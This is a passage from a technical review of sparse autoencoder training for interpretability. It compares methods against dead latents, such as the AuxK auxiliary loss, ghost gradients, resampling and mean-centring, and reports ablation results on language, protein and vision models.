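The sequence of revival and collateral death also occurs on real activations. Simon and colleagues tracked both kinds of dead latent on AlphaFold3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the protein model ESM3. On Stable Diffusion, the share of latents that were dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points during the collapse, while the share that were always negative rose by 76. After 100,000 steps the bias had learned less than 0.3% of the mean in all three models, so these SAEs were effectively training with a frozen bias.

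The $\gamma$ values at which AuxK helps in the synthetic runs do not transfer so easily to real layers. They come from small SAEs trained for up to 2 million steps, and recovery depends on the length of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with 98% of latents dead, but the mean is 160 times as long in AlphaFold3. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

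Real activations can also combine difficulties that occur separately in these datasets. The recovery experiments have a large offset, but all their directions are equally common and occur independently. SynthSAEBench has rare, correlated and nested concepts but almost no offset. Neither tests how well AuxK works when a latent for a rare concept also starts far below zero.

Both datasets represent every concept as a direction, but some concepts in a real network may not take that form. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents or how strongly they are correlated, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesses. In one check, JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's defaults had similar numbers of dead latents on the benchmark and on GPT-2 small. The most informative synthetic measurement, how closely an SAE matches the true directions, can't be made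 on GPT-2 because there is no list of true directions to compare with.

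## Ablations on real models: dead counts and reconstruction

Experiments on real networks have no known directions to compare the latents with, so they rely mainly on the share of dead latents and the reconstruction error. The most direct evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers train the same SAE with and without one component. Clean ablations of AuxK are rare because most comparisons also change the width, training length or initialisation. Some count dead latents without measuring reconstruction error.

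### AuxK and tied initialisation on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues tested AuxK on GPT-2 small, using an SAE with 2 million latents and $k=32$. They also varied tied initialisation, which starts each encoder row $w_i$ parallel to the latent's decoder column $v_i$ but lets both change during training. With neither method, up to 90% of latents were dead. With one or both, the number of dead latents jumped early in training and then generally fell. They attribute most of the improvement to the combination, so the improvement over 90% can't be credited to AuxK alone.

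The early jump in the dead count comes partly from the definition of a dead latent, which requires 10 million tokens without activation. Until training reaches that point, AuxK has no latents to train. All the latents that have never activated then enter the count at once.

Sparsity is a more likely cause of these dead latents than a constant offset. At most 32 of the 2 million latents fire on each token, so the average latent fires less than once in 60,000 tokens, and one that starts out slightly worse than the others gets very little gradient to improve it. A constant offset probably did not kill these latents, because GPT-2 has low outlier severity and Gao and colleagues start $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the geometric median of a sample of activations (the point with the smallest total distance to them), which removes most of any offset.

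Tied initialisation helps a latent on the rare tokens where it does fire. Suppose the latent fires alone with value $z$, its decoder column has length one, and the biases are zero. The gradient of the squared error is then

$$\frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial z} = -2\,(x\cdot v - z).$$

If $w = s\,v$ for some positive $s$, then $z = s\,(x\cdot v)$, so $x\cdot v$ is positive whenever the latent fires. The best value of $z$ is then also positive, and training adjusts the latent's strength without pushing it to zero. If $w$ and $v$ start in unrelated random directions, $x\cdot v$ is negative on about half of the tokens where the latent fires. On those tokens, the latent's output increases the error, and the gradient pushes its activation towards zero.

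In SAEs with 128,000 latents and $k=32$, tying the encoder rows to the decoder at initialisation also substantially lowered the MSE. Gao and colleagues also tried scaling the encoder rows so that the first reconstructions had the same length as the inputs. This made no difference when the rows were tied and slightly raised the error when they were not, so the direction of the rows mattered far more than their length.

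The GPT-2 ablation of AuxK concerns dead latents rather than reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues' experiment on attention outputs in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B is a better guide to the error. In that experiment, AuxK nearly doubled the number of live latents but lowered normalised MSE by only 3.6%.

In Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, 7% of the latents were dead. They lacked the compute to train it to convergence, and that share might have fallen with more training, since the dead count in the GPT-2 runs generally kept falling after the early jump.

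### The record of ghost gradients

Ghost gradients show how much the apparent value of a revival method depends on the baseline. Jermyn and Templeton proposed them in January 2024 as an improvement on resampling. A month later, Anthropic reported that a bug in its code had marked every latent as dead for the first $K$ steps of training, so the ghost gradient loss had acted on the whole dictionary. After fixing the bug, Anthropic found that the buggy version had reached a lower training loss (the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, without the ghost term) than the fixed version.

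In the same update, Anthropic wrote that ghost gradients were a big improvement in one-layer language models but that first experiments on larger models had shown little difference. It also said it did not understand well why or when they helped.

In March, Anthropic reported that bug fixes and other changes had lowered its training losses, and that several of its earlier interventions no longer helped meaningfully. The February report on ghost gradients now has a notice referring readers to this change of view.

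Anthropic published the new recipe in April. It still used ReLU and an L1 penalty, but fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, on a window of 10 million samples. It used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, and Anthropic had seen no further reduction in loss from either. Several parts of the recipe could affect how many latents survive:

- Decoder columns can have any length, and the penalty on each latent is weighted by that length. Anthropic thought this the most important change.
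- The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, which is another form of tied initialisation.
- The L1 penalty starts at zero and rises to its full weight over the first 5% of training.
- The learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%.

Anthropic did not test every change separately, so we can't tell which one kept the latents alive. The gradual penalty is a plausible candidate. In the February update, Anthropic had attributed dead latents to the L1 penalty killing them before they learned a useful direction, and a penalty that starts at zero gives them time to learn one.

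The published results come from small models. SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained for 200,000 steps of 4,096 samples each, reached a normalised MSE of 0.066 with about 39 active latents on the MLP of a one-layer model, and 0.163 with about 33 active latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model. These SAEs were trained with the recipe alone, and there are no matching runs that add a revival method.

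Anthropic wrote that it had increased the width to several million latents without issues. But in May, Templeton and colleagues reported the high death rates on Claude 3 Sonnet at widths of 4 million and 34 million. The recipe had made revival methods unnecessary on small models, but its death rate did not stay low for the widest dictionaries on a large model.

### Why the original ghost loss did worse than resampling

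Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes an independent replication on language models ranging from a one-layer model to Pythia-2.8B. Ghost gradients kept latents alive and improved on training with no revival method. But they typically did worse than resampling, because at the same number of active latents their reconstructions increased the language model's loss more.

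Google DeepMind found a likely reason by working out the gradient. The ghost loss gives the dead latents' combined output a fixed length relative to the error, however many latents contribute. Suppose $m$ latents are dead and all have the same pre-activation and decoder column. Each supplies $1/m$ of the output, and its gradient is proportional to $1/m$. A single dead latent then gets a gradient 10,000 times as large as it would get if it were one of 10,000. (If the decoder columns point in random directions, their outputs partly cancel, and the factor is closer to 100.)

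Google DeepMind multiplied the ghost loss by the share of latents that are dead, reasoning that a dead latent should not need a much larger gradient when most others are alive. This made the ghost loss competitive with resampling across the models tested.

Google DeepMind conjectures that the same reasoning explains why Anthropic's bug helped. The original ghost loss may have pushed too hard on each dead latent when few were dead. The bug marked every latent as dead, which made $m$ as large as possible and weakened the push on each one. In Google DeepMind's tests, the original loss performed steadily better as the initial period with every latent marked as dead grew from 0 to 100,000 steps, while the scaled version did not benefit from this period.

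Training also diverged occasionally when a latent that only seemed dead fired strongly. The ghost pass applies an exponential to the latent's pre-activation, so a pre-activation of 10 becomes about 22,000. Google DeepMind capped the exponential at one by using $\exp(\min(p_i, 0))$, and the divergence did not return. The cap has no effect on a truly dead latent, whose pre-activation is never positive. It limits the auxiliary activation but does not change the weight of the auxiliary loss.

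Google DeepMind also found that removing the factor that scales the ghost term to the size of the reconstruction loss had little effect. Switching ghost gradients off partway through training made little difference either, which suggests that they mainly help early on.

How ghost gradients compared with resampling also depended on the site. Resampling did relatively better on MLP neuron activations, while ghost gradients did relatively better on the outputs of the same MLPs, even though those outputs are a linear transformation of the neuron activations plus a constant. Google DeepMind suspected that better tuning at each site might remove the difference, and kept resampling as its default.

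Ghost gradients lost their advantage in Anthropic's experiments because the SAEs trained without them improved. An untuned baseline has more dead latents for a revival method to revive, so an ablation against it can show a large benefit that a better learning rate, initialisation or penalty schedule would also have produced. The same caution applies to the 90% death rate on GPT-2 small, because that baseline lacked tied initialisation.

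### Switching AuxK off on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, switched AuxK off to stress-test a new encoder. A standard encoder's pre-activations grow with the activation's length. Their encoder instead multiplies the cosine of the angle between the encoder row and the activation by the activation's length raised to a learned power. A power of 1 would recover the dot product, and a power of 0 would ignore length. The learned powers were well below 1.

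They trained BatchTopK SAEs with $k=80$ on 50 million tokens. The Qwen3-8B SAEs had 16,384 latents and the Gemma 2 2B SAEs had 9,216. Without AuxK the results were as follows, where the last column gives the cosine encoder's gain in variance explained (one minus the FVU), in percentage points:

| Activations | Dead, standard | Dead, cosine | Gain from cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5 |
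| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 54.2% | 0.1% | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 68.8% | 0.0% | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 60.2% | 0.0% | 6.7 |

With AuxK, the standard encoder had no dead latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. It explained 72.3% of the variance after 50 million tokens and 77.0% after 500 million. But these SAEs had 65,536 latents, four times as many as those without AuxK, so the two sets of runs are not directly comparable.

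The mismatch in width probably makes AuxK's effect on the dead count look smaller than it was. In another of Naihin and Stambler's tests, tripling the width of a standard SAE from about 16,000 to 49,000 latents at $k=80$ raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%, while the number of live latents grew only from about 3,700 to 5,200. Without AuxK, we should therefore expect an SAE with 65,536 latents to have a larger dead share than one with 16,384.

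The runs on Gemma 2 2B are more closely matched, with the same width of 9,216 and the same 50 million tokens. The recipe with AuxK left no dead latents, compared with 54–69% dead without it. This is good evidence that AuxK can revive most of a dictionary on an ordinary language model. However, Naihin and Stambler use the AuxK runs to compare how well latents detect labelled concepts, and they don't report matching reconstruction figures, so it is unclear how much the revived latents reduced the error.

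The cosine encoder reconstructs better than the standard encoder when most of the standard encoder's latents are dead, but it may have no advantage once AuxK has revived them. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with AuxK and 500 million training tokens, the standard encoder explained 77.0% of the variance and the two cosine versions explained 76.9% and 77.1%.

### High death rates despite AuxK

The selection rule can decide whether AuxK works at all. Naihin and Stambler repeated the experiment on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK, ordinary TopK and AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero on each token, including negative ones. Every SAE had 65,536 latents, about 80 active per token, 50 million training tokens and AuxK:

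| Selection rule | Encoder | Dead | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Standard | 0.0% | 0.723 |
| BatchTopK | Cosine | 0.0% | 0.726 |
| TopK | Standard | 91.7% | 0.641 |
| TopK | Standard, rows of length one | 80.5% | 0.680 |
| TopK | Cosine | 6.1% | 0.711 |
| AbsTopK | Standard | 92.4% | 0.636 |
| AbsTopK | Standard, rows of length one | 0.0% | 0.670 |
| AbsTopK | Cosine | 6.2% | 0.692 |

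Naihin and Stambler attribute dead latents to differences in the length of the encoder rows. If one latent's row is three times as long as another's, its pre-activation is three times as large at the same angle to the activation. A few latents with long rows can then be selected on most tokens, leaving the others with little gradient. Fixing every row at length one eliminated all dead latents under AbsTopK but only a few under TopK, so row length cannot be the whole explanation for TopK.

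AuxK may fail to break this dominance because a dead latent can match the missing part of the activation and still have too small a pre-activation to be selected, as in the worked revival step.

Training length is another possible cause. Gao and colleagues also used ordinary TopK with AuxK, but almost all their dead latents had disappeared by the end of training. Their GPT-2 runs used billions of tokens. If Naihin and Stambler's AuxK had the usual window of 10 million tokens, it could not act during the first fifth of a 50-million-token run, and many latents may still have been recovering when training stopped. Running TopK for 500 million tokens would test this.

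BatchTopK had no dead latents at the same budget, which may be partly because it shares the budget across a batch instead of fixing the number of active latents per token. Tokens whose activations have large norms produce large pre-activations, so they can have far more than 80 active latents. In the standard SAE trained on 500 million tokens, Naihin and Stambler found an average of 328 active latents on one such group of tokens. A latent that rarely fires elsewhere can stay alive by firing on a few of these tokens. Ordinary TopK allows only 80 active latents on each of them, which gives weak latents fewer chances to fire.

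The table also shows that reconstruction does not simply follow the dead count. Under AbsTopK, fixing the row length increased the number of live latents from about 5,000 to all 65,536, but the variance explained rose only from 0.636 to 0.670. The cosine encoder left 6.2% of latents dead and still reached 0.692. (The paper gives 0.709 instead of 0.723 elsewhere for what appears to be the same BatchTopK setting, so differences of about 0.01 deserve little weight.)

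An SAE can also preserve much of a language model's behaviour with most of its latents dead. Google DeepMind used an SAE with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 XL. More than half of the latents were dead, and about 60 were active per token. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised its loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while replacing them with zeros raised it above 10. Zeros are a weak baseline, though, and Google DeepMind did not consider this a particularly good SAE.

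### A cascade with AuxK switched on

In one version of the cosine encoder, each latent learned its own exponent for the activation's norm, with nothing to keep the exponents close together. On layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, about 43,000 of this version's 65,536 latents died within 500 steps, around step 5,500.

In Naihin and Stambler's explanation, the cascade began when some latents happened to receive more gradient early on. These latents increased their powers, which enlarged their pre-activations on long activations and raised the batch-wide selection threshold. Other latents fell below the threshold and stopped receiving gradient, so the latents that were already winning faced even less competition.

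After 50 million tokens, 83.4% of the SAE's latents were dead, and it explained 72.1% of the variance. In a second version, the latents' powers shared a common base and each latent learned only an offset from it, so the powers moved together early in training. That version ended with 0.4% of its latents dead and explained 77.2% of the variance.

Both versions used AuxK, so its presence alone cannot explain the collapse. AuxK also did not prevent or repair the collapse. Naihin and Stambler changed how the latents' scales could grow and kept the same auxiliary loss, which suggests that unequal competition between live latents was the main cause.

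### AuxK without centring on a protein model

The AuxK runs by Gao and colleagues and by Naihin and Stambler all start the shared bias at the geometric median. They therefore combine AuxK with a form of mean-centring. Simon and colleagues compared the two measures separately on layer 24 of ESM3, a protein model, where outlier severity is about 8:

| Method | Dead latents, approximately |
|---|---|
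| Baseline | 75% |
| AuxK | 25% |
| Mean-centring | close to 0% |

AuxK left 25% of the latents dead, which fits the theory well. At this severity, the formula for always-negative latents gives about 30%, and it overcounts because ESM3's activations have heavy tails. AuxK with ReLU can't train always-negative latents, so it may have revived nearly all the latents it could. But the total dead count alone doesn't prove that the remaining dead latents were always negative.

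Simon and colleagues also tried LayerNorm with rescaling, which centres each activation across its own dimensions and gives it a standard length. Dead latents fell to about 20%, slightly fewer than with AuxK. But the resulting SAE detected fewer known biological concepts than the baseline, despite having far more live latents. They compare the methods' reconstruction error on synthetic data but not on ESM3, where they judge the methods by dead latents and detected concepts.

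On Simon and colleagues' other models, AuxK helped in some cases but left at least 75% of latents dead in the worst. The language models did not need the same help, since the researchers could train SAEs with no dead latents on every one they tested. A death rate from a protein or vision model is therefore weak evidence of what AuxK would do on a language model, unless the activations have a similar offset.

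Centring also kept the death rate consistently low across the learning rates tested, whereas the baseline's varied widely. A researcher who tests only one learning rate could therefore find either a large or a small benefit from AuxK on the same activations. On some models, centring on the geometric median worked better than centring on the mean.

### When reconstruction is not the goal

Dead counts and reconstruction error don't measure how well some SAEs serve their main purpose. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, which represent a whole passage or query with one vector, and searched for medical passages by comparing sparse codes. When they trained on reconstruction without a second loss that matches queries to relevant passages, retrieval on the training domain became much worse. An auxiliary loss that lowers such an SAE's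 reconstruction error would therefore still need to be tested on retrieval.

The dead-latent window also counts texts instead of tokens. The training collection contains 244,600 texts, so a window of 10 million inputs would cover it about 41 times, and a latent that never fired in that window would have had many chances to fire on every text. For a language-model SAE, 10 million tokens are only a small sample of the text it might see. The same percentage of dead latents can therefore mean different things in the two settings.

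### Remedies without an auxiliary loss

Mean-centring, tied initialisation and the cosine encoder all reduce the number of dead latents without an auxiliary loss. Resampling and a gradually increasing L1 penalty can also keep the number low. Gao and colleagues trained baseline ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, with eight passes through 6.4 billion tokens and four rounds of resampling. On GPT-4, they replaced resampling with an L1 penalty that rose over the first 5% of training. The baselines generally had few dead latents, with counts similar to or lower than those of their TopK SAEs with AuxK.

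TopK still had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same width and sparsity, so the baselines were not better SAEs. But the activation rule and the revival method both differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether AuxK improves reconstruction more than resampling does. It does show that AuxK isn't the only way to get a low dead count.

Lowering the learning rate late in training may also reduce the number of dead latents. Gao and colleagues saw this in SAEs they had already been training, but they call the observation anecdotal and do not give a number. It fits the earlier explanation that large steps can kill latents by overshooting.

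After trying ideas from Anthropic's February update, Google DeepMind made $\beta_1 = 0$ its default for the Adam optimizer because it sometimes helped and was otherwise neutral. This setting controls how long past gradients influence updates. At 0, each update depends only on the current gradient, apart from the scaling by past squared gradients. Google DeepMind was judging SAE training in general and gave no dead count for this change. Anthropic had changed its view by March and used the common value of 0.9 in its April recipe.

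A calculation suggests why the benefit might be inconsistent. When a latent fires once after a very long silence, the common settings move each of its weights by about 32 times the learning rate in total, spread over many steps. With $\beta_1 = 0$ and the usual setting for squared gradients, the first update is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.001}} \approx 32$$

times the learning rate, all in one step. The latent no longer drifts after it falls silent, but the total movement is just as large. SparseAdam, which Wang and colleagues used, avoids the problem.

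A larger $k$ also keeps more latents alive, as Wang and colleagues showed on Llama-3.1-8B. Training could start with a large $k$, so that more latents receive gradients early, and reduce it later. However, latents that fired only because $k$ was large can stop firing when it is reduced, a risk that Simon and colleagues warn of. A test of this schedule would need to count dead latents after $k$ reaches its final value and compare the reconstruction error with that of an SAE trained at that value throughout.

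## Inspection of trained dictionaries: whether revived latents are useful

A latent can count as alive and still contribute almost nothing. The clearest example, which predates AuxK, is a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents that Neel Nanda trained on the MLP neurons of a one-layer language model and described in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). Nanda found no dead latents, but about 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, forming a separate hump in the histogram of firing frequencies. These rare latents didn't seem interpretable, and removing them lowered the share of the language model's loss that the SAE recovered, relative to replacing the activations with zeros, only from 92% to 91%.

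Many of these latents had probably been revived several times. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda gave new random weights to all latents that fired less than once in 100,000 tokens. After about 13 resets, the rare latents began to fire often enough to avoid being reset again. By the end of training, most of them fired about once in 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, so this crude form of resampling was completely successful as measured by the number of dead latents.

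Of the group's encoder rows, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average row, while the decoder columns pointed in many different directions. On one input, 95% of the group fired. A second SAE with a different random seed produced nearly the same encoder direction. When Nanda forced the weights to stay perpendicular to this direction, a new group formed around another one.

### Where the shared direction came from

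Anthropic's proposed explanation, from February 2024, is that the rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Other latents weight these neurons similarly but also have large weights on other neurons.

The shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ explains why the weights line up. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 0 on every token and its entry in $b_{\text{pre}}$ is 0.2, so the encoder receives about $-0.2$ from that neuron. If a latent has no useful decoder direction, the gradient lowers its pre-activation whenever it fires. This moves the encoder row along $-(x-b_{\text{pre}})$, which raises the weight on this neuron. A weight of 0.5 subtracts 0.1 from the pre-activation on every token, just as a negative encoder bias would. The constant part of the input is the same for all latents, so their rows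 grow in the same direction, while the weights on other neurons shrink towards zero.

On this account, the shared direction is a learned version of the constant shift that kills latents in Simon and colleagues' theory, and it doesn't represent a concept. That would explain why Nanda couldn't find one.

A commenter on Nanda's post had similarly suggested that the rare latents were still dying. A latent gets a gradient only when it fires, so the process slows as firing becomes rarer. In useful latents, the dot product of the encoder row and decoder column is close to 1. In the rare group it was spread evenly around 0, so many of these latents added a direction unrelated to the one that made them fire. The commenter expected such latents to fire less and less often, but Nanda had seen them fire more often late in training, so the explanation is incomplete.

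### The frequency floor under AuxK

Gao and colleagues remarked that AuxK's 10-million-token window sets a rough minimum on how often a latent fires. When a dead latent does nothing to reduce the main loss, AuxK still raises its pre-activation until it fires once and is no longer flagged as dead. The main loss then pushes the pre-activation back down, and after 10 million tokens without firing, the latent is flagged again and AuxK resumes. The interval between firings is therefore about 10 million tokens plus the time AuxK takes to revive the latent. With a small AuxK coefficient, revival presumably takes longer, so the latent can fire less often.

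A latent for a real concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would fire just as rarely, so frequency can't distinguish the two. AuxK might harm the latent for the real concept. Whenever that latent goes a long time without firing, the auxiliary loss trains it to reconstruct errors on unrelated text, which could pull it away from the concept it had learned.

Gao and colleagues found no separate group of rarely firing latents when they counted firings over 15 million tokens. Latents like Nanda's would have fired roughly 500 to 1,500 times each in that sample, so a large group of them would have been obvious. Gao's and Nanda's SAEs differ in too many ways to attribute the absence of this group to AuxK. The sample is also too small to show much about latents close to the floor, which would fire 1.5 times on average and not at all in 22% of cases. On synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso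 found latents that AuxK seemed to keep barely alive.

One way to separate useful latents from those that are barely alive would be to switch AuxK off late in training and see which stay alive. Another would be to delete each rarely firing latent and measure how much the error grows on the few tokens where it fires.

### Rare latents that work

A latent is not defective just because it rarely fires. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often a latent fires and how well a written explanation predicts its firing. One of the best-explained latents, for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle under the lungs), fired on 159 of 500,000 samples and had an F1 score of 0.97.

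Latents that fire frequently can be harder to interpret than those that fire less often. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined sparse autoencoders for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Almost none of the latents in the high-frequency band had a clear interpretation, so the study focused on latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency.

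Even latents that never fire on a large dataset may have learned something. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B SAEs that the website Neuronpedia lists as dead. The researchers described each latent by the words it promotes in the model's output, then generated prompts from those descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled latents on the residual stream and 9.1% of those on MLP layers, and many of the activated latents were easy to interpret. The paper calls these latents "revived", but their weights never changed; the original dataset lacked text that activated them.

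### Concept recovery and coherence

On protein models, researchers can check latents against known biology. Simon and colleagues used 187 concepts from SwissProt, a database of annotated proteins, and counted those that at least one latent detected with an F1 score above 0.7. The SAEs had $k=16$ and used a middle layer of ESM3:

| Latents | Concepts, baseline | Concepts, mean-centred |
|---|---|---|
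| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Quadrupling the baseline's width added 12 concepts, while centring the smallest SAE added 39. If the baseline's death rate of about 75% on this layer also applies at this sparsity, its widest version had around 2,000 live latents. The smallest centred SAE had about as many but found 27 more concepts. The baseline's live latents would then be less useful, as well as fewer at a given width, which fits the theory that many survive by aligning with the mean rather than by detecting anything specific.

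Simon and colleagues also computed monosemanticity scores, which measure how similar a latent's top-activating inputs are according to an independent model. On ESM3, centring doubled the number of latents scoring above 0.5. On the vision model DINOv3, the baseline latents had almost no meaningful scores, while most of the centred SAE's latents scored above zero. Each latent is scored separately, so ten copies of a good latent would all score well. The concept count avoids this problem by counting each concept once.

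Centring prevents latents from dying, so these results show the benefit of keeping latents alive from the start. We can't infer from them what latents revived by AuxK would have learned on the same layer.

Gao and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether the latents in SAEs trained with AuxK are useful. They used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment, and recorded how well the best single latent predicted each answer. Wider SAEs generally did better, and simple text patterns explained their latents more accurately. If most of the extra latents had been useless, we would expect little improvement. However, having more latents to choose from also makes a good match more likely.

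Bouchacourt and Brison come closer to the needed comparison. Adding AuxK to a medical-search SAE at the same width reduced its dead latents from 2,713 to 38 of 9,216. But the lower count alone doesn't show whether the revived latents improved the search.

### Equal live counts, different dictionaries

Two SAEs can have the same number of live latents and almost the same reconstruction error but very different dictionaries. Naihin and Stambler trained standard and cosine encoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using AuxK and 500 million tokens. Neither encoder had dead latents, and their reconstruction errors were almost equal. Naihin and Stambler then tested sparse probing, which measures how accurately a classifier can identify a labelled concept from a few latents. Using the best single latent for each of eight datasets, the classifier averaged 81.3% accuracy with the cosine encoder and 66.7%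 with the standard one.

To find the source of the gap, they paired latents from the two SAEs that fired on similar tokens and had similar decoder directions. Only 8,661 latents matched. When the probes were limited to matched latents, the gap shrank to 2.0 points. The standard SAE's other 55,789 latents added almost nothing to probing accuracy, even when each probe could use five latents. The quarter of tokens with the largest activation norms accounted for 86% of these latents' firings, so the latents mostly responded to norm rather than to a particular direction. They may still carry information that the eight datasets don't test.

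These unmatched latents may be the ones AuxK revived, but Naihin and Stambler did not trace which latents had died and returned. The unmatched latents make up 87% of the standard dictionary, and a narrower SAE trained on the same layer without AuxK had 83% of its latents dead. The difference in width limits this comparison, as does a difference in training length. There is also a plausible mechanism, since a weak latent has its best chance of being selected on tokens whose activations have large norms.

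The cosine SAE also used AuxK, and its unmatched latents did improve the probes, so training with AuxK doesn't necessarily leave a dictionary with useless latents. What a revived latent learns may depend more on how the encoder scores it against the others than on AuxK.

The difference did not show up in interpretability scores. When one language model described latents and another checked the descriptions, 20.1% of the standard SAE's latents passed, compared with 19.2% for the cosine encoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A revived latent could therefore look interpretable without having moved far from its random start.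 The 14.6-point probing gap is harder to dismiss because it is much larger than the 3-point gap between fully trained and partly random SAEs, although the two papers used different models and settings.

None of these studies isolates the latents that AuxK revived. That would require logging which latents AuxK flagged during training, then separately testing those that became active again. It would also help to check whether the same latents appear under another random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that latents that appeared in only one SAE had lower interpretability scores on average, though many scored well. The check should include decoder columns, because the encoder direction of Nanda's useless group was also consistent across seeds.

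### How lower error can reward wrong directions

Reconstruction error can't show whether revived latents are useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible point, without finding any structure. Reviving latents makes a dictionary effectively wider, so error should fall somewhat even if the revived latents are not meaningful.

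Experiments on synthetic data show that an SAE can have low reconstruction error and still miss most of the directions that make up its input. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 directions whose frequencies varied widely, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents each. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most frequent directions and missed the rare ones, which a wide dictionary is supposed to have room for.

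The correct directions sometimes even give a higher error than incorrect ones. In the case from *Sparse but Wrong* described earlier, the trained SAE had a lower error than the true dictionary because it was allowed too few latents per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso isolated the cause using five directions, each active on 40% of samples. One of them, $a$, tended to occur with each of the other four. The researchers started an SAE from the correct solution but allowed it an average of 1.8 active latents instead of the true 2. Training then mixed some of $a$ into the latents for the other four. When $a$ tended not to occur with the other four, training mixed in a negative amount of $a$ instead.

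A small calculation shows why. Take the tokens that contain direction $b$, and suppose there is room only for the latent that represents $b$. Direction $a$ is also present, with strength 1, on a share $q$ of these tokens. The shared bias supplies $a$ at its average strength $m$. If the latent for $b$ also adds an amount $c$ of $a$, the average squared error is

$$q\,(1-m-c)^2+(1-q)\,(m+c)^2,$$

which is lowest at $c=q-m$. If $a$ occurs on 40% of all tokens but on 60% of those with $b$, the best value is $c=0.2$. Mixing in that much of $a$ lowers the error from 0.28 to 0.24. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, $q=m$ and the best latent is pure.

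AuxK takes its target from the same error. On a token that contains both directions, using only the correct latent for $b$ leaves an error of $0.6\,a$. AuxK therefore trains a dead latent to represent $a$, even if a live latent for $a$ already exists and was excluded only because $k$ was too small. The revived latent could then duplicate the live one. No one appears to have tested how often this happens, but comparing the decoder columns of revived and live latents would be an easy first check.

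The problem may affect many SAEs in use. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that sparse probing worked best with around 200 active latents per token, while many public SAEs use fewer than 100. Wang and colleagues used 50 active latents per token when they measured a 3.6% lower error with AuxK. The best number may differ for the attention outputs they studied, but at that sparsity the improvement could come from better directions, duplicates or more blending.

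## What limits on the auxiliary loss control

Even when an auxiliary loss trains dead latents towards useful directions, it can make the SAE reconstruct worse by interfering with latents that already work. It can do so by four routes:

1. Shared biases: the auxiliary gradient can move $b_{\text{pre}}$, which changes every latent's pre-activation.
2. The error: if the code doesn't detach $e$, the auxiliary loss trains live latents to offset an output that the real reconstruction does not include.
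3. Gradient clipping: some training code shortens the gradient of all parameters together when it gets too long, so a large auxiliary gradient can shrink the main one.
4. Places among the $k$: a revived latent can displace a working one.

The usual limits are a small coefficient, a normalised auxiliary loss, a factor that depends on the number of dead latents, and gradient clipping. Few experiments vary any of these alone. Most of the effects described here therefore come from the formulas for AuxK and Adam, using gradient sizes chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them on a real SAE.

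### The effective weight of the coefficient

A coefficient of $1/32$ can make the auxiliary loss weak or strong, depending on how the code normalises the two losses. Gao and colleagues divide the main loss by a constant computed once at the start of training, but normalise AuxK by the current error on each token.

Suppose the constant is $V$, the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, and AuxK is divided by the current squared error. That error is $\text{FVU}\cdot V$ on average, so the total loss is roughly

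$$\frac{\|e\|_2^2}{V} + \alpha\,\frac{\|e-\hat e\|_2^2}{\text{FVU}\cdot V}.$$

Relative to the main loss, the weight on the auxiliary squared error is therefore $\alpha/\text{FVU}$. It rises as the SAE improves:

| FVU | Relative weight at $\alpha=1/32$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.03125 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.56 |

Li measured FVUs between 0.063 and 0.165 for public TopK SAEs on two small Pythia models. With this normalisation and the usual coefficient, SAEs with those FVUs would have relative weights between 0.19 and 0.50.

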